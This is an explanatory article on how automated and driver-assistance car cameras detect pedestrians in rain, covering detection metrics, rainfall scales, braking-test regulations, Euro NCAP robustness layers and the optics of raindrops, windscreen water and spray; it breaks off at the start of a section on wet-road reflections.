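# Testing how automated cars see pedestrians and obstacles in rain and storms

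## What is tested, and why dry-weather results do not cover rain

Automated cars, and many ordinary new ones, carry a camera behind the windscreen and software that finds people, vehicles and objects in its images. The camera, the glass in front of it and the software together form the car's vision system. In driver assistance, a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. One example is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. In automated driving, the system drives by itself within stated limits. Some cars also carry radar, which measures distance with radio waves, or lidar, which measures it with laser light, but cameras are cheap and record a lot of detail, so cars rely on them for much of the work of recognising pedestrians.

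Testers either drive the car at a surrogate pedestrian or run its software on stored images in which people have marked every pedestrian by hand. A surrogate pedestrian is a standard dummy that looks like a person to the car's sensors. Most published tests use dry weather, and official braking tests generally require it. Whether the results hold on a wet evening depends on how the conditions affect the steps from the camera receiving light to the car braking.

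### From light to braking

If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, the car will reach her in just under three seconds. Firm braking on a dry road, perhaps 8 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 12 metres, which leaves two seconds to detect her and start braking. On a wet road, where braking might be 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 19 metres to stop and has only a second and a half, even if the rain does not affect its camera.

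Light from a pedestrian passes through the air, the windscreen and the lens to the sensor, which records a brightness for each pixel. An image processor then sets exposure and colour. If a drop on the glass covers the pedestrian, or their coat comes out the same grey as the road behind, later steps have little or no information left for detecting them. *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications* (Brophy, Mullins and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways rain affects this stage. Pedestrians put up umbrellas and hoods, falling drops reflect and bend the light, and drops on the lens distort or hide what is behind them.

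The detector, a trained model, then draws a box around each object in the image and gives it a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. It may draw no box around the woman, label her wrongly, or put the box partly to one side of her.

The car ignores any detection that scores below a confidence threshold, even if the box is accurate. Brophy and colleagues set their threshold at 0.25. If the woman scores 0.6 in the dry and 0.2 in the rain, the detector has found her both times, but the car reacts only in the dry. Engineers could lower the threshold, but then the detector would mistake more reflections and signposts for people, and a car that brakes hard for a reflection risks being hit from behind. Detectors also tend to draw several boxes around one person, so a further step keeps only the highest-scoring of any boxes that overlap heavily. That step can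 reduce two people pressed together under one umbrella to a single detection.

A tracker then joins the detections from successive images into a path, with a distance, a speed and a direction. Single detections are often noise, so a tracker may require several before it confirms an object. Suppose it needs three in a row. If the detector finds the woman in 98% of images, it will find her in all of any three consecutive images 94% of the time. If it finds her in 60%, that falls to 22%. This arithmetic assumes that misses are independent and that the tracker allows no gaps. In practice, a drop on the glass can cause a long run of misses, and real trackers tolerate gaps. The example still shows that one missed image does not mean the pedestrian is lost, and that frequent misses delay the track even when the detector finds her in most images.

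Finally, the software predicts whether her path and the car's will cross, and brakes if the time left falls below a set value. A badly placed box can still cause an error here. If it shifts her track two metres to the left, the software places her on the pavement and the car drives on. Engineers often summarise the performance of the whole chain as the detection distance, the distance from which the system finds an object reliably enough to act. If rain cuts that distance from 40 metres to 20, the car in this example has less than a metre to spare on the wet road, or about a twentieth of a second.

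### How testers score a detector

The measure most relevant to a pedestrian's safety is recall, the share of the people or objects present that the detector finds. A detector that drew boxes everywhere would have perfect recall, so testers also compute precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct.

To decide whether a box is right they compare it with the one a person drew. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of the predicted box and the true box, divided by the area the two cover together:

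IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Suppose both boxes are 50 pixels wide and 100 high. If the predicted box is 10 pixels too far to the right, the two share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. If it is 20 pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.43, below the commonly required 0.5. The tester then counts the woman as missed, although the predicted box covers most of her.

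Average precision (AP) is a score from 0 to 1 that summarizes correct and false detections across all confidence thresholds. To calculate it, the tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. For AP50, a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. AP50:95 averages the results for ten minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95, so detectors that place boxes more exactly score higher. Two detectors with the same AP can miss different numbers of people at the confidence threshold chosen for a car. Researchers like AP because it does not depend on that choice.

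### How much rain is "heavy"

Rainfall intensity is the depth of water that falls in an hour, in millimetres (mm/h). One millimetre of rain is one litre per square metre, which is roughly the area an open umbrella covers. At 50 mm/h, the water that falls on the umbrella in an hour would fill fifty one-litre milk cartons, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's leaflet on the classes of rain and wind, *雨と風の階級表* (2026).

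Everyday words such as "light" and "heavy" are much less useful, because weather services define them differently. Rain of 5 mm/h is well into the heavy class in Norway, where the forecasting service Yr sets the lower limit at 1 mm/h in *What does light and heavy rain mean*. It is also heavy in Britain, where the limit in the Met Office's *Hazard Manager user guide* is 4 mm/h, and in the international SYNOP code for weather stations, whose bands appear in the instrument guide *LPM SYNOP METAR key*. It is moderate under the American Meteorological Society's *rain* entry, and light on the official scale on iHydro Sarawak (2026), which covers a Malaysian state with tropical downpours.

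| Scale (mm/h) | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Very heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yr | from 0.1 | 0.5–1 | from 1 | no separate band |
| SYNOP, from the *LPM SYNOP METAR key* | up to 0.5 | 0.5–4 | above 4 | no separate band |
| American Meteorological Society | up to 2.5 | 2.6–7.6 | above 7.6 | no separate band |
| iHydro Sarawak | 0.5–10 | 11–30 | 31–60 | above 60 |

According to The Independent's *Weather Wise*, British usage has a second scale for showers, on which "heavy" means 10 to 50 mm/h and "violent" means anything more. Test engineers also use their own definitions. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a camera experiment that took 25 mm/h as moderate rain and 100 mm/h as heavy. Unless it states the rainfall rate, a claim that a car "passed in heavy rain" could therefore refer to anything from 1 to 100 mm/h.

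The Japan Meteorological Agency describes how different rainfall rates affect driving. At 20 to 30 mm/h, drivers find it hard to see even with the wipers on fast. At 30 to 50 mm/h, a film of water can lift the tyres off the road at motorway speeds, so braking becomes ineffective. Above 50 mm/h, spray turns the surroundings white and driving is dangerous. These figures are hourly totals, which can understate how hard it is raining at a given moment. Ten minutes of rain at 60 mm/h followed by fifty dry minutes add up to only 10 mm in the hour.

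Intensity also doesn't account for drop size. Drizzle delivers little water, but its many small drops reduce visibility much more than light rain does, according to the American Meteorological Society. Careful testers therefore record the drop size distribution, which is the number of drops of each diameter in a cubic metre of air. They use a disdrometer, which measures the size and fall speed of raindrops.

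The source of the rain also matters. Testers cannot schedule natural rain or repeat it for the next car. Artificial rain is water that testers spray on a test site, and synthetic rain is rain that a computer draws into images. Many papers call both artificial and synthetic rain "simulated", although only the former wets the windscreen.

### The case for rain as a condition of its own

A detector learns what pedestrians look like from example images, not from rules written by engineers. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the boxes it draws match those that people drew on the examples. The YOLOv8 detectors that Brophy and colleagues tested have between 3.2 million and 87 million of these numbers. A trained detector works well on images like the examples, but engineers can't tell from its code or its results on sunny streets how it will treat a hooded figure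 behind rain-streaked glass, so they have to test it on such images.

A test made up mostly of dry images can hide poor detection in rain, even if it includes some rainy ones. Suppose a test contains 950 pedestrians in the dry and 50 in rain, and the detector finds 98% of the first group and 60% of the second. It finds 931 and 30 people respectively, so its overall recall is 96.1%. Yet it misses 20 of the 50 people in rain, more than the 19 it misses among the 950 in the dry. If recall in rain fell to 40%, overall recall would fall by only one percentage point, to 95.1%. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. Roughly one in ten of the daytime images that Brophy and colleagues drew from BDD100K, a large public collection of dashboard-camera pictures, were labelled "rain".

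The study found no systematic loss in rain across the several detectors tested on those images. The AP50 of one detector, Faster R-CNN, went from 0.39 to 0.38, while that of a mid-sized YOLOv8 model rose from 0.311 to 0.313. These scores alone would hardly justify a separate rain test. But average recall, which fell by only about 1% overall, fell by 6% for objects that were large in the image and rose by 2% for medium ones. Large objects in an image are often close to the car, although this group mixed pedestrians with cars, buses and trucks. The label "rain" was also coarse: it covered drizzly streets, downpours, drops on the windscreen and at least one scene in which the rain seems to have stopped. The results rule out the claim that any rain at all blinds a camera. They are also the best reason to measure the effect of rain rather than assume it, because the effect varies with the detector,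 the object and the rain.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance falls short, even if no part has broken. A circumstance that exposes such a weakness is called a triggering condition. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes it as a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. Xia and colleagues treat rain as a typical example, one that can cause missed detections, false detections, misplaced objects and wrong decisions. The standard requires developers to give evidence that the car behaves safely in known scenarios. Rain is clearly a known scenario, so a developer who tests only in dry weather leaves out part of that evidence.

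Crashes in rain are common. In the United States, about 574,000 crashes a year, a tenth of the total, happened in rain or mist between 2019 and 2023. They killed 2,810 people a year, or 7% of road deaths, according to the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* Roads also stay wet after rain stops, and FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?*, which uses older ten-year averages, attributes 16% of crashes to wet pavement.

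These figures give the share of crashes that happen in rain. Without the share of driving that happens in rain, they cannot show how much riskier a wet mile is. They also come overwhelmingly from human drivers. FHWA's *Rain and Flooding* notes that rain makes roads slippery as well as hard to see, so the 574,000 crashes cannot be attributed to poor visibility alone. The figures do show that rain is an ordinary part of driving and that a system that fails in rain will fail often.

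Every automated driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, including weather, in which its makers designed it to work. If the makers exclude storms and the car will not drive in them, one could reasonably object that it doesn't need to be tested in them.

Even if a car's operational design domain (ODD) excludes heavy rain, the car must still recognise when rain passes the limit. If the limit is, say, 30 mm/h, the car must be able to tell 25 mm/h from 35, and its makers can check that only in rain of about that strength. They also need rain tests to decide where to set the limit. A trip that starts in sunshine can also run into a cloudburst on a motorway. The car then has to keep detecting people and stopped vehicles until it reaches a safe place to stop, which may mean minutes of driving in conditions the ODD excludes. The UN rules on automated driving of June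 2026 require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to the combined accounts of the rules and accompanying guidance by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulations, and UN News (2026). A competent human caught in a cloudburst slows down and looks for a place to pull in. Waymo's recall of driverless taxis over flooded roads suggests that water on the ground can matter as much as water in the air.

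The objection hardly applies to driver assistance, because the human decides whether to set out, and a pedestrian in the storm depends on whatever AEB the car has. It has some force for automated driving. A car that reliably stays off the road when rain exceeds 30 mm/h need not brake for a dummy in 80 mm/h rain as well as it does in the dry. It needs to detect the downpour early and stop without hitting anyone, which calls for a different storm test with a different pass mark.

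## What official tests require in rain

Braking tests for ordinary cars specify the scene, the speeds and dry weather. Rules for automated driving instead require the developer to state the conditions in which the system operates and show that it is safe in them. How much rain the tests include therefore depends largely on the limits the developer has chosen.

### Braking tests required by law

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on cars and light trucks built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The online edition of the federal regulations still gave that date on 6 August 2026 (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). Hulshof (2026), writing for a supplier of test equipment, reported in *FMVSS 127* that the rule faced a court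 challenge early that year.

The car must warn the driver and then brake by itself, and it passes only if it does not touch the surrogate pedestrian. The tester may choose any speed within these ranges:

| Pedestrian in the FMVSS 127 test | Pedestrian's speed (km/h) | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 5 | 10–60 | day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 8 | 10–60 | day |
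| Child coming out from behind two parked cars | 5 | 10–50 | day |
| Adult standing in the car's path, facing away | 0 | 10–55 | day and dark |
| Adult walking along the road ahead of the car | 5 | 10–65 | day and dark |

"Dark" means 0.2 lux or less, roughly the light on a moonlit country road, and the tester repeats the dark runs with low and high beams. These runs are hard for a camera, but testers may not do them during precipitation or when fog or smoke affects visibility. The road must be dry, and every sensor and the windscreen in front of it must be free of obstructions.

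The test surface also has to grip well enough for a car to brake at about 1 g, or 10 metres per second squared. Suppose a car brakes from 60 km/h at 9 metres per second squared and stops just short of the dummy. If it detects a pedestrian at the same distance on a wet road, where it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it hits the pedestrian at 40 km/h.

FMVSS 127 also has two tests for false braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. These tests are also run in dry conditions, so they cannot show whether a car brakes for reflections on a wet road.

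The standard addresses rain only indirectly, by requiring a warning light. The system must continuously check itself for faults, including "performance degradation caused solely by sensor obstructions", and alert the driver when it finds one. It must also alert the driver if it adjusts its performance so far that it would no longer meet the standard. Mud on the windscreen clearly counts, but it is less clear whether falling rain does. The braking requirements apply only in the dry conditions of the test, so a manufacturer could argue that a system weakened by a downpour still meets them. The standard also has no procedure for testing the light. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government checks samples afterwards, so in practice the manufacturer decides first whether heavy rain should trigger the warning.

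Many other countries apply *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which came into force on 22 January 2020. An authority approves each type of car before it goes on sale, based on tests by a recognised laboratory called a technical service. The regulation covers systems that avoid or soften collisions with cars and pedestrians, according to the Spanish text in BOE, Spain's official gazette. A set of amendments, phased in from May 2024, made the pedestrian test stricter, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* records. In the basic pedestrian test, a dummy crosses at 5 km/h in front of a car travelling at 20 to 60 km/h, on a dry road in at least 2,000 lux of daylight. Unlike the American standard, the regulation allows some impact speed at the upper end of that range.

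Under the regulation, a car may perform worse in other conditions, but the system must not switch off in them. The European Commission proposed letting the technical service verify this and attach its findings to the test report, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which marks the proposal as superseded. Such a check would catch a system that switches off in rain, but not one that stays on with half its detection range.

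### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, publishes star ratings for car buyers. Its tests are not legally required, but manufacturers design for them. The July version of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) requires track tests to be run on a surface with no visible moisture, with no falling precipitation and visibility of more than a kilometre.

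The scoring is more gradual than in FMVSS 127. In a crossing test at 60 km/h, a car that stops in time earns full marks, one that hits the dummy at 10 km/h or less earns three quarters, and one that hits it at more than 30 km/h earns nothing. The manufacturer predicts the result for every combination of speed and impact point. The laboratory then checks a few at random, including three from the standard range of each pedestrian scenario.

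In 2026 Euro NCAP added "robustness layers", which are changes to a standard test such as a faster pedestrian, a different starting point, darkness or roadside clutter. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, attributes the addition to Euro NCAP's own research, in which some cars that scored well in a simple test braked much less effectively when testers placed traffic cones along the road or partly hid the pedestrian behind an object. The researchers concluded that manufacturers can tune a system to a narrow set of test conditions without making it equally dependable outside them.

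One of Euro NCAP's robustness layers, "adverse weather conditions", covers rain, fog, dirt, ice and moisture together, but the protocol provides no laboratory test to verify it, even on request. The laboratory does run track tests with changes to the pedestrian's speed or starting point, and Euro NCAP's secretariat can ask for track tests of darkness, headlamp glare and clutter. The track layouts in *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) include rubbish bins, lamp posts, parked bicycles and an oncoming car with its lights on, but none uses water.

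Instead, the manufacturer submits data from real roads. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) asks how it validated the system, what dataset it used and what evidence it has that the system classifies objects correctly. This could be better evidence than a track test if the manufacturer has driven through a lot of real rain, but the requirement is weak. The protocol requires "performance" in darkness, but in rain it requires only that the function be available, meaning that it can detect and classify objects. Palao and colleagues say some loss of performance is acceptable as long as the function keeps operating. The protocol also gives no rainfall intensity for the layer.

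The weather layer is worth very few points. In the scenario with a child running out from behind parked cars, robustness accounts for 0.25 of the 2.5 points. Ten layers share that 0.25, so weather is worth 0.025. Across all the pedestrian scenarios, weather is worth about 0.11 of 10 points, so a manufacturer could skip it and lose roughly 1% of its pedestrian score.

Euro NCAP's protocols include night tests with pedestrians, but they have no rain test and do not require a car to perform as well in rain as in the dry. The protocols of ANCAP, the Australasian rating programme, largely follow Euro NCAP's. CarExpert nevertheless reported in *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here* that the new ANCAP protocols test whether systems perform as well at night and in rain as in daylight.

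### What the layers do to a camera and a radar

In a 2026 conference paper, *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how the layers affect the sensors themselves. They fitted a saloon with a production-grade camera behind the windscreen and a long-range radar in the front grille. Robots drove the car towards dummy vehicles while satellite positioning recorded the true distance to within 2 cm. The researchers compared each sensor's output with the true position and discarded detections that were too far off to belong to the target. For each band of distance, they calculated a detection rate by dividing the number of moments at which the sensor found the target by the number at which it produced an output.

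Darkness impaired the camera most, making it detect the target much less often and misjudge its distance and speed. Turning the target at an angle to the car reduced the camera's detections between 100 and 150 metres and increased its distance errors at closer range. The other layers made no significant difference to the camera, and the radar showed only small changes in a few tests. This fits the physics, since a camera, unlike a radar, depends on visible light.

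These results aren't direct evidence about pedestrians or rain, because all the targets were vehicles and Perez and colleagues left out every layer that Euro NCAP assesses with field data, including weather. They concluded that manufacturers could meet most of the new requirements by retuning the software that decides when to brake, without buying better sensors. That conclusion can't be extended to rain, because they expect, from earlier studies, that the layers assessed with field data will significantly affect what the sensors detect.

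### Rules that leave the limits to the developer

Standards and laws for automated driving require an argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe. A fixed set of braking tests would be a poor way to approve a self-driving car, because it will meet far more situations than any test programme can contain.

ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from triggering conditions such as heavy rain is acceptable, but it sets no rainfall rate or detection distance. A companion standard, ISO 34502 (2022), gives a framework for choosing test scenarios and separates problems of perception, traffic and vehicle control. Rain can cause perception problems by obscuring a pedestrian and control problems by making the road slippery. Another companion standard, ISO 34503 (2023), standardizes how to describe an operational design domain, including its weather, so that a developer can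 write a rainfall limit instead of a vague phrase like "light rain".

These standards are voluntary, and developers judge their own compliance unless a regulator or customer asks for an outside assessment. ISO's work on sensors in bad weather also includes ISO 24650, which covers how well a cleaning system clears a sensor. That is useful for a camera with dirt or water on it, but even with a clean lens, the detector may still miss a pedestrian in heavy rain.

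EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must describe the conditions the system is designed for (its operational design domain), including weather, and show that the system recognises when it is reaching the limits of that domain and responds safely. A national approval authority and its technical service examine the documents, audit how the manufacturer manages safety, and run their own tests. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) discusses ways to show that a system meets a safety threshold and which metrics can define it.

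The UN rules on automated driving, from June 2026, take a similar approach. The manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. Assessors audit it, test the vehicle and expect reports once the vehicle is on the road. New UN regulations usually take at least six months to enter into force, so these are unlikely to bind anyone before early 2027.

Under either set of rules, two approved cars can have very different abilities in rain. One developer might set its car's limit at 10 mm/h and work mostly on detecting when rain exceeds that, while another might set the limit at 50 mm/h and have to show that its car still detects pedestrians in rain that heavy. To judge what an approved car can do in a storm, a passenger or city official would need to know its stated limit.

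This approach can cover rain much more fully than a dry braking test, depending on how much evidence the assessor demands. A developer that chooses its own scenarios, rainfall rates and metrics can choose ones that suit its system. An assessor who asks how often the system misses pedestrians and obstacles at each rainfall rate will learn much more than one who accepts a statement that the car "operates safely in moderate rain".

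### Why the braking tests stay dry

The main reason is repeatability. A car's rating should not depend on which laboratory tested it or when. Euro NCAP requires the pedestrian dummy to move within 0.2 km/h of its set speed and allows the car to stray only 5 cm sideways on a straight approach. When the laboratory checks a manufacturer's predicted impact speed, it allows a difference of 2 km/h. Palao and colleagues list repeatability across laboratories among the conditions a new test element had to meet, along with controlled execution and a reasonable amount of testing. The United States also has a legal reason, since federal vehicle safety standards must be stated in objective terms.

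Rain makes this kind of control difficult. If one car is tested in 20 mm/h of rain and another in 35 mm/h, the difference in their scores may come from the weather. Sprayed water is easier to schedule, but it falls unevenly over a track. Wet roads also add variation in grip, which testers have worked to remove even from dry tests. In 2021 the international carmakers' association OICA proposed a change so that road grip would not limit a car's performance in the UN test, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2021).

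A strong objection to dry tests is that even precise results don't show how well a system will detect a pedestrian on a wet evening. Euro NCAP's own research supports this objection. If a few traffic cones can disrupt a system that does well in the standard test, nobody should assume that it will cope with spray, reflections and a wet windscreen. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has called for wet tests.

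The difficulty of repeating the same rain is a good reason not to award stars for a difference of 2 km/h measured under a sprinkler, but a much weaker reason to avoid wet tests altogether. A laboratory could test the same car dry and then under spray and report only large losses in performance, which would require less uniform rain than ranking cars does. It could also spray the windscreen until the camera can no longer see and check that the driver gets a warning. Euro NCAP could require manufacturers to state the rainfall rates in which they collected their field data, which would need no new track equipment. Palao and colleagues foresee adding weather to the assessment in 2029 or later, probably with more use of simulation and real-world driving.

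## How rain and storms change the camera image

Sprinklers over a test track can reproduce falling drops and a wet windscreen, but not a dark sky or the spray behind a lorry. Whether such a test resembles a real storm depends on which of these effects hides pedestrians from the camera. Testers can partly work that out from optics before running the test.

### Drops in the air

A raindrop between the camera and a pedestrian deflects some of the light coming from her. It also deflects some daylight from elsewhere into the lens, which adds a whitish veil to the image. Kanazawa and Uchida (2024), in *Rainfall intensity estimations based on degradation characteristics of images*, describe both effects with a standard formula for haze:

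I = J·t + A·(1 − t)

J is the object's brightness without rain, A is the brightness of the veil, t is the share of light that gets through, and I is the brightness the camera records. Suppose a coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale of 0 to 255, the wall behind it 80, and the veil 230. If t is 0.81, the camera records about 76 for the coat and 108 for the wall. Both look brighter, but the contrast available to the detector falls from 40 to 32.

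To calculate t, one needs to know how many drops of each size the air holds. The usual starting point is the Marshall-Palmer distribution of 1948:

N(D) = N0 exp(−ΛD)

N(D) is the number of drops per cubic metre for each millimetre of diameter D. N0 is 8,000 per m³ per mm, and Λ = 4.1 R^(−0.21) per mm, where R is the rainfall intensity in mm/h. As R rises, Λ falls, so large drops become more common.

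Raindrops are so much larger than the wavelength of light that each one removes light over about twice its cross-section. Half of that light hits the drop, and the other half bends slightly as it passes the edge. Adding up the drops of all sizes gives the extinction coefficient σ, which measures how quickly light fades with distance:

σ = ∫ 2 (πD²/4) N(D) dD = πN0/Λ³

Rain multiplies the contrast of an object at distance d by t = exp(−σd), where σ is the extinction coefficient. In rain falling at 50 mm/h, the slope Λ of the drop-size distribution is 1.80 per mm and σ is 0.0043 per metre, so an object 50 metres away keeps 81% of its contrast.

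| Rainfall (mm/h) | σ (per km) | Contrast left at 50 m | Contrast left at 100 m | Left at 50 m with thunderstorm drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 92.5% | 86% | 97% |
| 50 | 4.3 | 81% | 65% | 91% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 72% | 52% | 86% |

The calculation reduces to σ = 0.365 R^0.63 per km. Kanazawa and Uchida published 0.364 R^0.63, but they started from the same drop distribution, so the match confirms only the algebra. *Review of Calculations of Extinction for Visible and Infrared Wavelengths in Rain* (Miers, 1983) provides a better check because it lists relations based on measured drops. Its coefficient for widespread rain is 0.32, close to the calculated value. The coefficient is 0.51 for drizzle and 0.16 for thunderstorms, because more of the water in thunderstorms is in large drops. The last column of the table uses the thunderstorm value.

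Drop sizes can also change within one storm. In an example that Miers reproduces, N0 fell from about 15,500 to 3,800 between one half-hour and the next, while rainfall stayed between 5 and 6 mm/h. Two test runs at the same rainfall intensity can therefore differ in visibility.

The calculation assumes even rain, no mist and spherical drops. At 100 mm/h, about 80% of the light falls on drops that are no longer round, according to *Model for optical forward scattering by nonspherical raindrops*. Counting twice the cross-section probably overstates the loss for a camera, because light that bends at a drop's edge turns by only a few hundredths of a degree and lands roughly where it would have anyway. In Kanazawa and Uchida's photographs of a Japanese river valley, taken in rain of up to 48 mm/h, the loss mostly corresponded to between half and twice the cross-section. For scenery nearer than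 about 100 metres, their method often measured more haze than the theory predicts. But it also measured haze in dry weather, so it can't establish what happens at 50 metres.

Even if that figure is accurate, losing a fifth of the contrast at 50 metres should not hide a pedestrian who stood out clearly in the dry. The loss matters more for someone in grey against a grey wall, whose confidence score may already be close to the threshold, and for anyone far away. *A Study on the Impact of Rain on Object Detection* (2025), which isolated the effect of rain in the air as far as possible, found that this effect grew with distance and varied between detectors. This haze is unlikely to cause false detections.

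The Japan Meteorological Agency says that drivers see their surroundings turn white when rain exceeds 50 mm/h. But a person should still be able to make out large dark objects almost 700 metres away at that intensity, according to a formula in Miers. Falling drops alone therefore don't explain why drivers see so little, or why a camera would miss a pedestrian at 40 metres. Water on the glass, spray, poor light and reflections are more likely causes.

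### Streaks

Raindrops close to the camera appear as streaks because they move during the exposure. A drop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 metres a second, so it moves 65 mm in a 10-millisecond exposure. If a camera shows a 1.7-metre adult 40 metres away as 64 pixels tall, a drop 2 metres from the lens leaves a streak 49 pixels long and 1.5 pixels wide. At 20 metres, the streak is 5 pixels long and much less than a pixel wide, and it merges with its neighbours into haze. *GSRAIN* (2026), a method for adding rain to computer models of driving scenes, also treats near rain as streaks and distant rain as haze.

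The near streak is almost as tall as the adult, but it is faint. The drop takes 0.3 milliseconds to pass any one point, so the camera records the background there for 97% of the exposure. If the drop has a brightness of 200 and the coat behind it 50, the streak raises the coat's brightness by less than 5. *GTAV-NightRain* (2022), a collection of computer-generated night scenes, cites a similar limit of 3.9% for the drop's share of the exposure.

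Rain streaks are nearly always brighter than what is behind them. Garg and Nayar, in *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*, showed that a drop acts as a lens with a field of view of about 165 degrees, so it gathers light from the sky as well as from the scene behind it. They filmed drops falling in front of six stripes of different greys, and every drop brightened the image by a similar amount whichever stripe it crossed. Streaks should therefore interfere most with dark clothing, dark tyres and people in front of a hedge. They can also break up narrow shapes such as a child's legs or a bicycle frame.

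A longer exposure makes rain less visible. In experiments at Columbia University, the visibility of rain fell as 1/√T as the exposure time T increased from 8 to 125 milliseconds, a fourfold drop over that range. A car can't take much advantage of this because at 50 km/h it travels 1.7 metres in 125 milliseconds, which would smear everything nearby in the image.

Rain streaks seem unlikely to cause many false detections. Wind tilts them, but within one image they nearly all lean the same way, according to *A Survey on Rain Removal from Video and Single Image* (2019), so they look more like a texture than a person. From a moving car, they also spread outwards from the direction of travel. Columbia University's work on detecting rain in video found that a given drop brightens a pixel for only about one image. A tracker will usually discard anything so brief.

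### Water on the glass

A drop on the windscreen stays in view much longer than a falling drop and covers far more of the image. If a lens with an opening 3 mm wide sits 50 mm behind a drop 4 mm wide, all the light it receives from a patch 0.8 metres wide at a distance of 40 metres passes through the drop, along with some of the light from a surrounding patch 5.6 metres wide. When the drop is directly between the lens and an adult at that distance, it disturbs all the light from about half the person's height and some of the light from the rest.

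A water drop on the glass in front of the camera bends light more than it blocks it, so a piece of sky or a headlamp may appear where the pedestrian should be. Because the camera focuses far beyond the glass, the misplaced light appears as a blur. In a wind-tunnel experiment, Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab (*Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances*, 2022) observed that larger drops blurred the image more strongly, while many small drops lowered the contrast over a wider area. An even film of water does less harm than drops of either size because it hardly shifts the image. If the film ripples, it stretches and displaces outlines, so the detector may find the pedestrian but place the bounding box to one side of her.

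Drops on glass can also produce false objects that last. A drop that catches the light of a tail lamp looks like another lamp, and it moves independently of the road as it runs down the windscreen. A tracker could follow it through many images, which is much less likely with a drop falling through the air.

How much water lands on the glass depends on the car's speed as well as the rainfall, because a moving car runs into drops that would have landed ahead of it. For a windscreen that slopes at 30 degrees to the horizontal, with drops falling at 6.5 metres a second, the water it catches relative to level ground is:

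(v sin 30° + 6.5 cos 30°) / 6.5

Here v is the car's speed through the air in metres per second. The ratio is 0.9 for a parked car, 1.9 at 50 km/h and 3.0 at 100 km/h. Wind changes v, so at 50 km/h a headwind of 10 metres per second raises the ratio from 1.9 to 2.7, and a tailwind of the same strength lowers it to 1.2. A gusty storm can therefore double the water on the windscreen even if the rainfall stays the same. Side winds also drive rain onto cameras that would otherwise stay fairly dry.

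Pao and colleagues used steeper ratios for sensors at the front of a car, rising from 1.4 at 50 km/h to 4.0 at 75 km/h and 10 at 100 km/h. Simple geometry gives 2.1, 3.2 and 4.3 for an upright surface, so doubling the speed only doubles the ratio, while theirs increases sevenfold. Air flowing around the car complicates the calculation by carrying small drops past the glass. A tester would do better to measure the water reaching the camera than to rely on either set of ratios.

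Wipers clear the view only briefly. At 50 km/h in 50 mm/h of rain, the windscreen in this example receives about 27 millilitres of water per square metre every second. If the camera looks through 10 square centimetres of glass and all the water arrives as 2 mm drops, about six drops land in its view each second. The image gets worse until the next wipe, so missed detections tend to occur in consecutive images. The passing blade probably spoils only one or two images. A worn blade that leaves an arc of water in front of the lens is worse, because the arc affects every image.

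At high speed, airflow also pushes drops off the glass. In slow city traffic, where most pedestrians are, drops tend to stay until the wiper reaches them. Rear and side cameras usually have no wiper, so a single drop can blur the image of a child behind a reversing car for as long as the drop stays on the lens.

### Spray from other vehicles

Tyres break the water on the road into droplets much finer than rain, and fine droplets remove more light for the same amount of water. If all the droplets have diameter D and take up a fraction W of the air's volume, the extinction coefficient is σ = 3W/D. By a formula in Miers, rain of 20 mm/h holds about one gram of water per cubic metre of air. That gram removes 1.5% of the light over 10 metres if the drops are 2 mm across, and 26% if they are 0.1 mm across. If a lorry throws up ten grams per cubic metre as 0.1 mm droplets, 5% of the light gets through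 the same distance.

These droplet sizes and amounts are illustrative, but they show how a short cloud of spray can hide more than a long stretch of rain. Spray conceals people and objects behind or beside the vehicle that produces it, such as a motorcyclist, a stopped car in the next lane or a worker on the hard shoulder. A pedestrian who waits for a lorry to pass and then steps out may emerge from its spray, leaving little time to react. Spray is usually thickest near the ground, so a fallen branch or a lost tyre disappears before the roof of a car does.

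Spray can also make a detector draw too large a box around a vehicle if it counts the white cloud as part of the vehicle. Vehicles keep raising spray after the rain stops, for as long as the road is wet, and the dirt in it leaves a film that the wipers smear. A test with one car under sprinklers would miss most of these effects.

### Reflections on wet roads

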